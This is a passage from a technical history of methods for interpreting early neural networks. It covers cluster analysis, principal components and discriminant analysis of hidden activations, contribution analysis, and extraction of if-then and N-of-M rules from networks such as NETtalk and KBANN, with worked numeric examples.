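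Bochereau and Bourgine first sorted the weights into clusters of nearly equal values and replaced each weight by its cluster's average. A unit then depends only on how many active inputs belong to each cluster, and no longer on which ones. If a hidden unit has a bias of −2.6 and average weights of 0.8 for aces, 0.6 for kings, 0.4 for queens and 0.2 for jacks (again invented numbers), its activation reaches 0.5 when

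0.8A + 0.6K + 0.4Q + 0.2J ≥ 2.6

where A, K, Q and J are the numbers of each card. Dividing by 0.2 gives 4A + 3K + 2Q + J ≥ 13, or "the hand has at least 13 points". For an activation s other than 0.5, the right-hand side becomes ln(s / (1 − s)) minus the bias.

They also divided the units into "hard" and "soft" ones. A hard unit is nearly always off or fully on, so they could treat its activation as 0 or 1. Soft units take values in between. When the inputs to a unit are all hard, a simple program can list every combination that turns the unit on.

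The resulting conditions are not independent, because a hand has 13 cards and a long suit leaves less room for the others. Bochereau and Bourgine followed these constraints from unit to unit and derived rules for the opening bid that could be compared with those of an expert system. But averaging the weights and rounding the activations both change the network slightly, and Baron does not report how often the rules and the network chose the same bid.

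### Sensitivity analysis with hidden units

Guo and Uhrig did not have to interpret any hidden unit when they ranked the nuclear plant's variables by averaged derivatives in 1992. In a network with one hidden layer, an input x can affect the output y by several routes, and the derivative adds them up:

∂y/∂x = y(1 − y) · [ u + Σ v · h(1 − h) · w ]

Here u is the weight of a direct connection from x to the output, if there is one. For each hidden unit, w is the weight from x, h is the activation and v is the weight to the output. The XOR network of 1985, with its single hidden unit, gives these values for either input:

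| Inputs | Direct route | Route through the hidden unit | Slope of the output unit | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −4.2 | 5.4 | 0.093 | 0.11 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | −4.2 | 0.9 | 0.108 | −0.36 |
| 1, 1 | −4.2 | 0.0 | 0.097 | −0.41 |

Switching on one input when both are off raises the output from 0.10 to 0.88, although the derivative's average over the four patterns, −0.25, suggests that each input mildly suppresses the output. The derivative does not capture this rise because it describes only very small changes, and the output rises steeply only once the input is some way above 0. Measurements in a power plant vary continuously, so it makes more sense to ask about small changes there than in a problem with yes-or-no inputs.

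The method needs no knowledge of the subject, and a computer can apply it to a network of any size. But it only ranks the inputs. It could not have shown that the family-tree network represented generations, because no input stands for a generation.

### Why reading by hand stalled

Baron concluded that the family-tree, sonar and bridge studies proved the value of looking inside networks but offered no general method. Each reading was "domain specific". To interpret the hidden units, a researcher had to know the family trees, the acoustics of echoes or how bridge players value a hand, and had to start again with the next network. A researcher working this way is also likely to find only features that already have a name.

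All three readings relied on weights attached to input units, whose meaning was known. A hidden unit connected directly to labelled units is easier to interpret. In the family-tree network, 216 of the 576 weights run from one hidden layer to another, with no labelled unit at either end. To interpret one of these weights, a reader must first interpret the two units it connects, and any error in interpreting them carries over to the weight.

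Distributed representations also made networks harder to read, because a single unit in them reveals little. Researchers had no routine way to check their readings. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers had not yet adopted causal methods, in which one changes a unit and observes the effect on the output, because networks seemed simple enough to understand directly.

That became less true as networks grew. Hinton had compared the network's features to the terms scientists use to state their laws, but added that scientists would not normally accept a theory made of a very large number of statistical laws whose predictions took heavy computation to work out. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in *Perspectives in Memory Research*, wrote that even the simplest networks had complex behaviour that was hard to describe analytically, so much of the research was exploratory. By August 1989 the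 question had reached the computer magazine *BYTE*, in Touretzky and Pomerleau's *What's hidden in the hidden units?* (1989).

Some researchers pruned their networks until they were small enough to read. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, whose network NETtalk learned to pronounce English text, instead looked for clusters in the activations of the whole hidden layer.

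## Clustering and principal components of activations, 1987 to 2000

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes a standard version of NETtalk with 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights, far too many to read from a Hinton diagram. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg retrained the network from different random weights, it performed about as well, but its weights were completely different. They could work out what some hidden units did, but could not find units with the same function in two networks, so even a perfect interpretation of one network's weights would not have applied to another.

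Researchers turned to activations. They ran inputs through a trained network with its weights frozen and recorded the hidden layer's response to each. In NETtalk, each response is a vector of 80 numbers, or a point in 80-dimensional space. If the network processes two inputs similarly, their points should lie close together, regardless of which units are active.

NETtalk's limited capacity gave good reason to expect some order among the points. Random changes of up to 0.5 in every weight hardly harmed its performance, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that each weight carried about four bits of information, and the whole network about 80,000. Their dictionary of 20,012 words took up nearly 2,000,000 bits, so the network could not store it word by word and would have to exploit regularities in English spelling.

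### How cluster analysis builds a tree

Suppose a network has two hidden units and has to decide whether the "i" in a word is long, as in "five", or short, as in "tin". The word "give" is an exception, because a final "e" usually makes the vowel long. These activations are invented:

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| tin | 0.1 | 0.3 | short |
| fin | 0.1 | 0.2 | short |
| five | 0.8 | 0.3 | long |
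| hive | 0.8 | 0.1 | long |
| give | 0.7 | 0.6 | short |

Hierarchical cluster analysis starts from the distance between every pair of vectors. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. For "five" and "give", the distance is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.

| | fin | five | hive | give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tin | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| fin | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
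| five | | | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| hive | | | | 0.51 |

The procedure joins the closest pair, "tin" and "fin", at a distance of 0.10, and then "five" and "hive" at 0.20. Later joins require a rule for the distance between groups. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, lists three common rules. Complete linkage uses the distance between the two groups' farthest members, single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members, and a third rule averages the distances over all pairs. Under complete linkage, "give" is 0.51 from the "five" and "hive" group and 0.72 from the "tin" and "fin" group, so it joins "five" and "hive". The last step joins the two remaining groups at 0.73. The result can be drawn as a tree, with the height of each join showing its distance. One branch contains the words without a final "e" and the other contains the words with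 one. The other two rules give the same tree with different heights.

### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden vectors for each letter-to-sound correspondence, such as "c" pronounced as "k", and clustered the 79 averages by complete linkage. The highest division in the tree completely separated the vowels from the consonants. Below it, the vowels grouped mainly by letter, while the consonants followed a mixed scheme that depended more on similarity of sound.

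They repeated the analysis on three networks with different starting weights and found the same hierarchies, apart from some details. This was the best argument for studying activations, because the networks had something in common that was not visible in their weights. The result also fitted what they saw in single units. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities, and about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input.

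Rosenberg trained another version of NETtalk. In the standard version, the output units stood for features such as the position of the tongue. Rosenberg gave each sound its own output unit, so the training signal did not indicate which sounds were alike. He then averaged the hidden vectors for each of 48 sounds across 1,000 new words. Vowels and consonants again separated almost perfectly, but this time the vowels divided by tongue position (front or back, then high or low), and the consonants grouped by the letter that usually spells them. This was nearly the reverse of the earlier order within the two groups. The studies differed in their output codes, their training words and the way they averaged, and any of these could explain the change.

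For ten of the vowels, Rosenberg also used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis. Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. A weighted combination of them predicted the textbook values for tongue position with a correlation of 0.96, and those for tongue height equally well. Fitting three factors to ten vowels is a lenient test, but the network's mistakes were consistent with this result, since it tended to confuse vowels that speakers make in similar ways.

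The network had never received any information about tongues, so Rosenberg counted how often each vowel in the dictionary was spelled with each letter. The vowel of "boot", for example, was spelled with "o" 46% of the time and with "u" 51% of the time, and the vowel of "book" was split evenly between the same two letters. A similar analysis of these counts, with four factors instead of three and no network, predicted tongue position with a correlation of 0.95. For height the correlation was 0.79, which was not statistically significant with so few vowels.

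Rosenberg believed that nobody had described this regularity of English spelling before, so the analysis produced new knowledge. But most of the vowel map came from the training data, and a simple table of counts would have revealed it. Only the better fit for height suggests that the hidden layer had combined information from several letters. Without comparing the network with such a table, a researcher can easily credit it with structure that a simple summary of its inputs would show.

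### Nouns and verbs

Elman's best-known cluster tree came from a simple recurrent network with 150 hidden units. Elman (1990) generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words, and trained the network to predict each next word. Every word had its own input unit, so the input did not show that "cat" and "mouse" had anything in common. Elman then ran the whole sequence through the network again, recorded more than 27,000 hidden vectors, and averaged the vectors for each word.

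The tree separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns included groups for food and breakable things. Large animals such as "lion" and "dragon" formed their own group because they were the ones that came before verbs such as "smash".

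Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could produce such a tree even without learning. The hidden layer receives its own previous state, so its activations depend heavily on the preceding words. Nouns of the same kind occur in the same contexts, and averaging over those contexts would make their vectors alike. Elman therefore clustered all the individual vectors. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no occurrence of a word appeared in another word's branch. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly formed one group and those at the end another. The branch for "girl" was arranged the same way.

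In a further experiment, Elman replaced "man" throughout with a new word, "zog", and passed the sentences through the network with the weights frozen. "Zog" took the place in the cluster tree that "man" had occupied. Its input unit had been off throughout training, so backpropagation had never adjusted the weights leading out of it, and its position must have come from the words around it. Elman compared this to a language learner guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its surroundings. The tree therefore partly reflects the network's predictions before a word arrived. A tree from the same network before training would have helped to separate what the network had learned from what the word order supplied.

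### Principal components

A tree shows which states are similar, but not the order in which the network passes through them. Elman wanted to follow the hidden layer through a sentence, so he needed a plot of the space of hidden states. Principal component analysis (PCA) provides one by finding the directions in which the points vary most. For the five words above, it has four steps.

1. Subtract the average vector, here (0.5, 0.3), from every vector. "Give" becomes (0.2, 0.3).

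2. Build the covariance matrix S. Each entry takes two units, multiplies their deviations for each word, and adds up the products. (Dividing by the number of words changes neither the directions nor the percentages below.) The result is

   S = [ 0.54 0.04 ; 0.04 0.14 ]

   with the two rows separated by a semicolon. Unit 1 varies far more than unit 2, and the two hardly vary together.

3. Find the eigenvectors of S, the directions v that the matrix stretches without turning, so that S v = λ v. The stretching factor λ, the eigenvalue, measures the variance in that direction. Here the eigenvectors are (0.995, 0.099), with λ = 0.544, and (−0.099, 0.995), with λ = 0.136. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, 0.68, so the first component holds 80% of it and the second 20%.

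4. Project each vector onto the components to be kept, by multiplying its deviations by the eigenvector's entries and adding. On the first component "give" scores 0.2 × 0.995 + 0.3 × 0.099 = 0.23.

The other words score −0.40 ("tin"), −0.41 ("fin"), 0.30 ("five") and 0.28 ("hive"). One number now replaces two, losing 20% of the variance. In a real network, the same steps might reduce 70 dimensions to two or three, which a researcher can plot.

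### Following grammar through a sentence

*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) applied PCA to the activations of a network's 70 hidden units. The network predicted the next word in sentences that could include relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Here "feed" has to agree with "boys", even though "Mary chases" comes between them. The network failed when training began with the full mixture of sentences, so Elman started with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in steps to 75%. Trained this way, it correctly predicted a plural verb after "boys who Mary chases".

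To find out how the network kept track of number, Elman compared two sentences that it had not met in training:

- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

On the second principal component, their paths separated at the first word, stayed apart throughout the relative clause, and met again at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer matters. A plot of components 1 and 3 separated subjects from objects and distinguished the three types of verb, while component 4 separated nouns from verbs.

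On components 1 and 11, a simple sentence traced a characteristic path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause traced nearly the same path, shifted to one side, and a clause inside that one was shifted again. The shift indicated how deeply the current clause was embedded, though it became unreliable after about three levels. Ten components each account for more of the variance than component 11, so a plot of only the largest ones would not have shown this pattern.

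The paths for singular and plural stayed apart exactly as long as agreement required, which suggests that the network used this difference. But Elman also found differences that were not needed for prediction. When a sentence ended in successive relative clauses, the network could predict the next word without information about the earlier clause, but its state still depended on that clause. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had trained such a network on a finite-state grammar and found clusters that encoded the whole path through the grammar. Other researchers later used clusters of this kind as the states of finite automata. Wermter tried both clustering and PCA on a single recurrent network and judged them "too static and too low-level" to interpret its classifications.

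### Bullinaria's reading network

Most of these studies checked their clusters against what a linguist would expect. Bullinaria used a harder test, checking whether the analyses agreed with the network's outputs. His network was a descendant of NETtalk with a window of 13 letters, 300 hidden units and an output unit for each sound. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, it pronounced all of them correctly, including the exceptions, so any analysis that put an exception with the wrong vowel misdescribed the network. It also scored 98.8% on a standard set of 166 invented words.

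About 30 hidden units would have been enough for the task. Bullinaria used 300 because he wanted to model the effects of brain damage, and so needed a network in which no single unit mattered much.

The average activations for the 65 main letter-to-sound correspondences formed a sensible tree, with vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in separate groups. But a tree of 72 occurrences of "i" in individual words misplaced some of them. Although the long and short vowels seemed clearly separated, "give" was among the long vowels with "gibe", and "pint" was among the short ones with "tint". Words ending in "-ind", such as "kind", were also on the wrong side. The tree reflected the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel, but not the exceptions the network had also learned.

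The distances between the "i" words were a reason for caution about the clusters, as they averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of only 0.8. Points in a space with many dimensions tend to be about equally far apart, and a clustering program will still draw a tree from small differences in distance. The exceptions still fell in the wrong clusters when the network was reduced to 30 hidden units.

The first three principal components held only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a plot of them would leave out three-quarters of it. Two components were enough to separate vowels, consonants and silent letters, but "give" and the "-ind" words were again in the wrong place. With 30 hidden units the figures rose to 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%, only a slight improvement.

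Bullinaria also tried multi-dimensional scaling, which moves points on a flat plot until the rank order of the distances between them matches the original as closely as possible. For the average vectors, distances on the plot had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the original distances, compared with 0.56 for a plot of two principal components. The exceptions moved towards the edges of their clusters but did not cross into other clusters.

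Discriminant analysis starts from known groups, here the words with a long "i" and those with a short one, and looks for the direction that best separates them. The total variance in any direction, S, is the sum of the variance between the groups, B, and the variance within them. The method looks for the direction with the largest B/S. A ratio of 1 means perfect separation, with no spread inside either group.

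With 160 words, Bullinaria got a score of 1.0000. He then assigned the words to two groups at random and got 1.0000 again, so the perfect score gave no information about the network. A direction in this space consists of 300 adjustable numbers, and 160 words impose only 160 conditions on them, so a direction can be found to fit any grouping.

More data made the problem clearer but did not solve it. When Bullinaria used all 511 occurrences in the training set, the real groups scored 0.98 and random ones 0.61, but the direction misclassified new words that the network pronounced correctly. He then generated 14,766 real and invented words. The score fell to 0.83, and thousands of words lay in a zone where the two groups overlapped. He could remove the overlap by adjusting the direction step by step, but the words nearest the dividing line were still not the ones for which the network's output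 was least certain. The same adjustment could also separate random groups, though not when he repeated the test with only 30 hidden units.

The problem is partly due to the method's objective. Discriminant analysis favors compact groups, but a network can separate words correctly without them. The sigmoid is almost flat at large totals, so once a word is well on the correct side of the line, its exact position makes almost no difference.

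### Projecting onto the output weights

Bullinaria's remedy was to use the directions that the network itself had learned. An output unit's total input gives the position of the hidden vector along one particular direction, which the unit's weights determine. Suppose that the unit for the long vowel in the five-word example has weights of 10 and −10 and a bias of −3:

| Word | First principal component | Total at the output unit | Output ("long") |
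|---|---|---|---|
| tin | −0.40 | −5 | 0.01 |
| fin | −0.41 | −4 | 0.02 |
| five | 0.30 | 2 | 0.88 |
| hive | 0.28 | 4 | 0.98 |
| give | 0.23 | −2 | 0.12 |

The output is correct for every word. "Give" is close to "five" in the hidden space, but the output weights define a line that separates them. PCA and clustering can't show this line because they use only the hidden activations and treat differences in all directions as equally important.

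In the reading network, a plot of the totals for the long and short "i" separated all the words correctly. The groups were spread out, scoring 0.72 on the measure that discriminant analysis tries to maximise. Bullinaria then compared the earlier directions with the true one. In the network with 300 hidden units, the direction from discriminant analysis was 113 degrees from the true one, and the step-by-step adjustment reduced this to 63 degrees. In the network with 30 hidden units, the angle was 24 degrees before the adjustment and 3 degrees after it, so most of the error came from the spare units.

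The words closest to the dividing line were mostly exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations such as "wind". If words near the line take longer to settle, people should be slower to read them aloud, which broadly matched experimental results. The plot also explained the effects of damage. When Bullinaria shrank all the weights by the same factor, the points drifted along roughly parallel paths, and those nearest the line crossed it first. These were mainly rare exceptions, which the network then pronounced as if they were regular. Patients with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury, make the same kind of error.

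The projection is always consistent with the network because it is the network's output just before the sigmoid. This also limits it as an explanation, since it shows how the output layer divides the hidden space but not how the earlier weights moved "give" across the line. The method is this simple only because the network has one hidden layer and a separate output unit for each sound. The original NETtalk represents each sound with several output units together, so it would have no single direction for the long "i".

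### Contribution analysis

In 1989 Sanger had proposed another way to take the output weights into account. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain the reasoning: a large weight matters little if the unit behind it is barely active, and a very active unit matters little if its outgoing weight is small. Sanger therefore multiplied the two. With h for the activation of a hidden unit and v for its weight to an output unit, the contribution is

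C = s · v · h

where s is 1 if the output unit should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the correct answer and a negative one pushes it away. For the long-vowel unit above, with the bias treated in the same way:

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tin | −1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| five | 8 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| give | −7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

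Unit 1 pushes "give" towards the long vowel, in line with the spelling rule, and unit 2 helps to override this effect. From the activations alone, "give" appeared to be only a slightly unusual member of the "five" group.

A full analysis produces an array of contributions, one for every combination of hidden unit, output unit and input. Sanger took slices of this array from a small version of NETtalk, one for each output unit or each hidden unit, and applied PCA to each slice. A slice for an output unit shows which hidden units act together to produce its output, and a slice for a hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to.

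Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks whose inputs also connect directly to the output units. Hidden activations only partly explain how such networks compute their outputs, because the direct connections bypass the hidden layer. They trained three networks to add two numbers and compare the sum with a third, three to do the same with products, and three to do both. The components differed between networks, but all the networks separated the problems by whether the answer was greater, less or equal. Those that had learned both operations also separated addition from multiplication.

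Some of the separation by answer in these results may come from the formula, because s is taken from the correct answer, which the network does not have when it processes an input. Shultz and Elman met this problem with a network that had to tell apart two interlocking spirals. The contributions made opposite points on the two spirals look alike, and they concluded that multiplying by the sign of the target had obscured part of the solution. Leaving out the target's sign would avoid this, but then the sign of a contribution would no longer show whether it helped.

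Contributions also measure how fragile a network is. In the example, the contributions for "give" add up to only 2 in the right direction and unit 2 supplies 6, so removing that unit would reverse the answer. Bullinaria and Nick Chater counted the inputs that depended on a single contribution like this. For another simple task, the share fell from 100% in the smallest networks that could learn it to zero in networks with more than about 150 hidden units. A reasonably robust network needed tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units. Discriminant analysis had also produced false directions most easily in such large networks, so making a network more robust made it harder to analyse.

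### Are the clusters concepts?

Elman was careful not to read too much into the noun and verb clusters. The network had grouped the words for edible things together, but nothing connected the group to food. McClelland compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio. On this view, the clusters group words by how they are used, and a network would need some contact with the world before the clusters could have meaning.

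The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in an activation space, and that it gets its content from its relations to other positions in that space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that, on this view, two individuals could not share a concept. If one network has 80 hidden units and another has 300, their spaces have different numbers of dimensions, and a position in one has no counterpart in the other.

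Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 2000, in *Content and cluster analysis*, with a way to compare networks of any size. Their method ignores the positions and uses only the distances. For each network, they calculated the distance between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs, and then correlated the two lists. Suppose that a second network for the "i" words has three hidden units, with activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) for "tin", (0.1, 0.7, 0.5) for "five" and (0.2, 0.6, 0.9) for "give":

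| Pair | Two hidden units | Three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| tin, five | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| tin, give | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| five, give | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The correlation is almost 1, so by this measure the two networks represent the words in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours and found that their hidden layers were similar by this measure, even when the networks had different numbers of hidden units and different input encodings. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had seen the same thing informally when three versions of NETtalk produced nearly the same tree.

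This answers the objection that nobody can compare two spaces of different size. It is harder to settle whether the shared structure amounts to a concept, because the distances don't show how the rest of the network uses the hidden layer. Two networks could have identical hidden vectors for the five words, and so a correlation of 1, but different output weights. If the second network had output weights of 10 and 0 and a bias of −5, it would still pronounce "tin", "fin", "five" and "hive" correctly, but it would make "give" rhyme with "hive".

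## Turning weights into if-then rules, 1988 to 1996

Interpretations made by hand did not carry over from one network to the next. If-then rules have the same form in every field, so a procedure for turning weights into rules would work as well for medicine as for bridge. According to Baron, this is why researchers moved on from studying internal representations.

Most of the early methods take one unit at a time and search for conditions that guarantee it will activate. A unit activates when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds its threshold, which is its bias with the sign reversed.

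### Gallant's connectionist expert system

Stephen Gallant's 1988 medical network had units for symptoms, diseases and treatments, and a few extra units to help it tell cases apart. Each unit could be +1 for true, −1 for false or 0 for unknown. Gallant included 0 because a doctor rarely has every test result.

The system could often settle a unit's value with some of its inputs still missing. With w for a weight and u for the value of the unit at the other end, it drew a conclusion when

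|Σ w·u over the known inputs| > Σ |w| over the unknown inputs

The right-hand side is the most that the missing inputs could add to the total or subtract from it. If the left-hand side is larger, the missing inputs cannot change the sign of the total, so the unit is true if the known sum is positive and false if it is negative.

As an invented example, suppose that a disease unit has weights of 4 for swollen glands, 3 for fever, −2 for a cough and 1 for a rash, and a bias of −1. The bias counts as known, so if the doctor reports only swollen glands, the known sum is 3. The missing inputs could shift it by up to 6, so the system cannot conclude anything yet. It uses a heuristic to choose which missing value to ask for. If it asks about fever and the patient has one, the known sum rises to 6 and the missing inputs could shift it by only up to 3. The system can then conclude that the patient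 has the disease, whatever the answers about the cough and the rash.

The system could also justify this conclusion. It listed the inputs that had pushed the total upwards and added them to a rule in order of weight, until their combined weight exceeded that of the inputs left out. Here it would produce "IF swollen glands AND fever THEN conclude the disease". The inputs left out cannot reverse the total, so the rule holds for any patient. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, found it amusing that the program justified its conclusions with if-then rules when its knowledge base contained none. Doctors judged the medical rules "reasonable", according to Baron, who found no other results for them.

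The 1987 paper covers a case in which several output units compete and only the one with the highest total comes on. In a small example from it, the system knows that input V2 is true but not the values of V1 and V3:

| Unit | Bias | V1 | V2 | V3 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7. Their weights for V1 and V3 are so similar that these inputs could change the gap by at most 2, so the system rules out G2. G3 leads G1 by only 3, and V3 could change that gap by 9, so the system asks for V3. G1 wins by 6 to 0 if V3 is true, and G3 wins by 8 to −4 if it is false. V1 could change the gap between G3 and G1 by only 1, so the system never needs it.

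Gallant's larger test was an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. The task was to work out from eight unreliable gauges which of eight faults had occurred, if any. Gallant argued that a handwritten rule such as "if a hydrogen gauge shows a problem, conclude that there is a hydrogen problem" would be brittle, because it ignores the other gauges. The network learned the task in about a minute and was right 81% of the time, with the cases weighted by importance. Gallant calculated in a companion report, *Bayesian Assessment of a Connectionist Model For Fault Detection* (2013), that no method could average more than 83%. That report dates from the same year as the test but was posted online much later.

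The report also gives a formula for the best weights, which makes them easy to interpret. A gauge that is wrong with probability e should have a weight proportional to ln((1 − e)/e), with a sign that depends on the fault. The logarithm is 2.9 for the taste reading, which is wrong 5% of the time, 1.1 for a hydrogen gauge that is wrong 25% of the time, and 0 for a gauge that is wrong half the time.

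Gallant remarked that the trained network diagnoses a hydrogen problem even when both hydrogen gauges look normal, provided the other readings fit. By Gallant's own figures this is an error, because the other readings fit a broken fuel cell equally well and the fuel cell scores higher overall. Multiplying the importance and frequency of each fault by the probability of two normal hydrogen readings gives 20 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.75 for hydrogen and 2 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 1.28 for the fuel cell. Anyone with the figures can check the network's behaviour quickly once it is written as a rule.

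### Searching for subsets of weights

Gallant's program produced a rule for each conclusion as it came up, but describing everything a unit does requires finding every set of conditions that turns it on. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) presented such a search, the KT algorithm, and tried it on a network that detected wind shear with infrared sensors. The algorithm found both confirming and disconfirming rules.

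Suppose that unit A has weights of 2 from B, C and D, a weight of −2 from E, and a threshold of 3. Every input is either 0 or 1. No single input is enough. Any two of B, C and D add up to 4, which is enough as long as E is off. All three add up to 6, and E can only reduce this to 4. The search therefore returns four rules for A:

- B and C and not E
- B and D and not E
- C and D and not E
- B and C and D

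It also finds "B and C and D and not E", but drops it because the last rule already covers it.

A unit with k inputs has 2^k sets of inputs to consider, which is 128 for seven inputs and 1,048,576 for 20. If a rule could include each input as itself, negate it or omit it, 20 inputs would give 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. But the sign of an input's weight determines whether to consider the input as itself or negated, because an input with a positive weight helps activate the unit only when it is on, and one with a negative weight only when it is off.

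Włodzisław Duch's online overview, *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, describes the usual heuristic for shortening the search, which is to try the largest weights first, then pairs of large weights, and so on up to a maximum number of conditions. With 20 inputs and at most four conditions, only 6,195 sets remain. This limit excludes any rule that needs more than four conditions, and it can still leave too many rules to manage. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, who set this limit in 1988, got more than 400 rules for one output unit.

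A faster search would not have helped much, because the correct list of rules can be enormous. If a unit has 20 inputs with equal weights and any ten of them are enough, the complete list has 184,756 rules, none of them redundant. A person can state the same condition in one line as "at least 10 of these 20". Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed this pattern in the output of their own subset search. For example, the four rules for A amount to "3 of B, C, D, not E". They therefore wrote a program that looks for N-of-M rules directly.

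### Building rules into a network

Their method starts before training, with a program called KBANN that turns existing rules into a network. One of their examples has four rules:

- A if B and C
- B if not H
- B if G and not F
- C if I and J

KBANN makes a unit for each conclusion and each condition, and two more for the two ways of establishing B. It puts heavy weights on the links that the rules require and sets the thresholds so that the network gives the same answers as the rules. If the heavy weights are 4, for instance, C can have a threshold of 6, because I and J together supply 8 and either alone supplies only 4. The unit for "G and not F" can have a weight of 4 from G, −4 from F and a threshold of 2. B also has a threshold of 2, so either of the two units below it can turn it on.

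KBANN then adds links with small weights everywhere else, including some from an input K that no rule mentions. These links allow training to add conditions that the experts left out. Backpropagation uses a set of examples to adjust all the weights, with the same kind of weight decay that had made the family-tree network easier to read.

The hidden units of such a network have names from the start, which no earlier method could provide. But bad starting rules can do harm. Towell and Shavlik tested this with the MONK's problems, artificial puzzles about figures with features such as head shape and jacket colour. In the second puzzle, a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of six statements about it are true. They gave KBANN 15 faulty versions of this rule, and with seven of them the network could not learn its training cases. Replacing one required condition with an irrelevant one was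 enough to cause this failure. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the puzzle reliably from 47% of the cases.

### Six steps from weights to N-of-M rules

The extraction method assumes that a unit's links fall into groups and that the links within a group are interchangeable. Towell and Shavlik's earlier conference paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrates the procedure with a single unit, Z, which has seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9.

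1. Group the links with similar weights. The program repeatedly merges the two closest groups and stops when no two are within 0.25 of each other. Z's links form one group with weights near 6.1 (from A, C and F) and another with weights near 1.1 (from B, D, E and G).

2. Replace each weight by the average of its group, as Bochereau and Bourgine had done with the bridge network. The weights become exactly 6.1 and 1.1.

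3. Remove the groups that make no difference. For Z, this removes the light links.

4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds by backpropagation, because the first three steps may have changed when each unit comes on. The program also makes the sigmoid steeper, so that units behave more like switches. Z needs no adjustment.

5. Write each unit as a rule with weights. Z is on if 6.1 × (the number of true inputs among A, C and F) is more than 10.9.

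6. Get rid of the numbers where possible. One true input gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the rule becomes "if 2 of A, C, F then Z".

The third step is safe because of the following sums:

| Heavy inputs on | Total with no light inputs | Total with all four light inputs | Above 10.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | never |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | never |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | always |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | always |

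A single heavy input falls 4.8 short of the threshold, and the light links can add at most 4.4. Two heavy inputs turn Z on by themselves, so the light links never change the result and can be removed. If the threshold were 10.4, one heavy input and all four light ones would turn Z on, and the light links would have to stay.

Grouping also shortens the search. Seven separate links have 128 combinations, but the program only needs to count how many links are on in each group, which leaves 4 × 5 = 20 possibilities. Towell and Shavlik estimated that their method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links, while that of subset search grows exponentially.

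Some units keep more than one group. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that comes on if

5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z) > 10

The sixth step turns this into three rules: 2 of B, C, D, E (10.2); 1 of B, C, D, E and 2 of X, Y, Z (12.1); or all of X, Y, Z (10.5). If this would take more than five rules, the program leaves the inequality as it is.

Real units seldom have a group that, like Z, is irrelevant in every possible case. So the program also runs through the training examples, switches off one group at a time, and deletes any group whose absence never changes whether the unit is on. This shortens the rules, but they can disagree with the network on cases unlike the training examples, because a group that matters only in some rare situation may be deleted from the rules while still affecting the network.

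### How readable were the DNA rules?

Towell and Shavlik's main test came from molecular biology. A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where an enzyme attaches to start copying a gene. The network had to recognise promoters in sequences of 57 nucleotides, the units of DNA that biologists write as A, C, G and T. It had four input units for each position, or 228 in total.

The starting knowledge was 14 rules from the biological literature. They required the right letters at two contact sites, about 10 and 35 positions before the gene, and a suitable twist in the DNA, known as conformation. Each rule had to match perfectly, so the rules identified none of the 53 promoters in the data.

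From the trained network, with its 3,000 or so links, the program extracted nine rules, which classified new sequences about as well as the network did. One of the four rules for the site at position −35 is a weighted sum of three patterns of letters. Rearranged as a table, it gives each letter in five neighbouring positions a score:

| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
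| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
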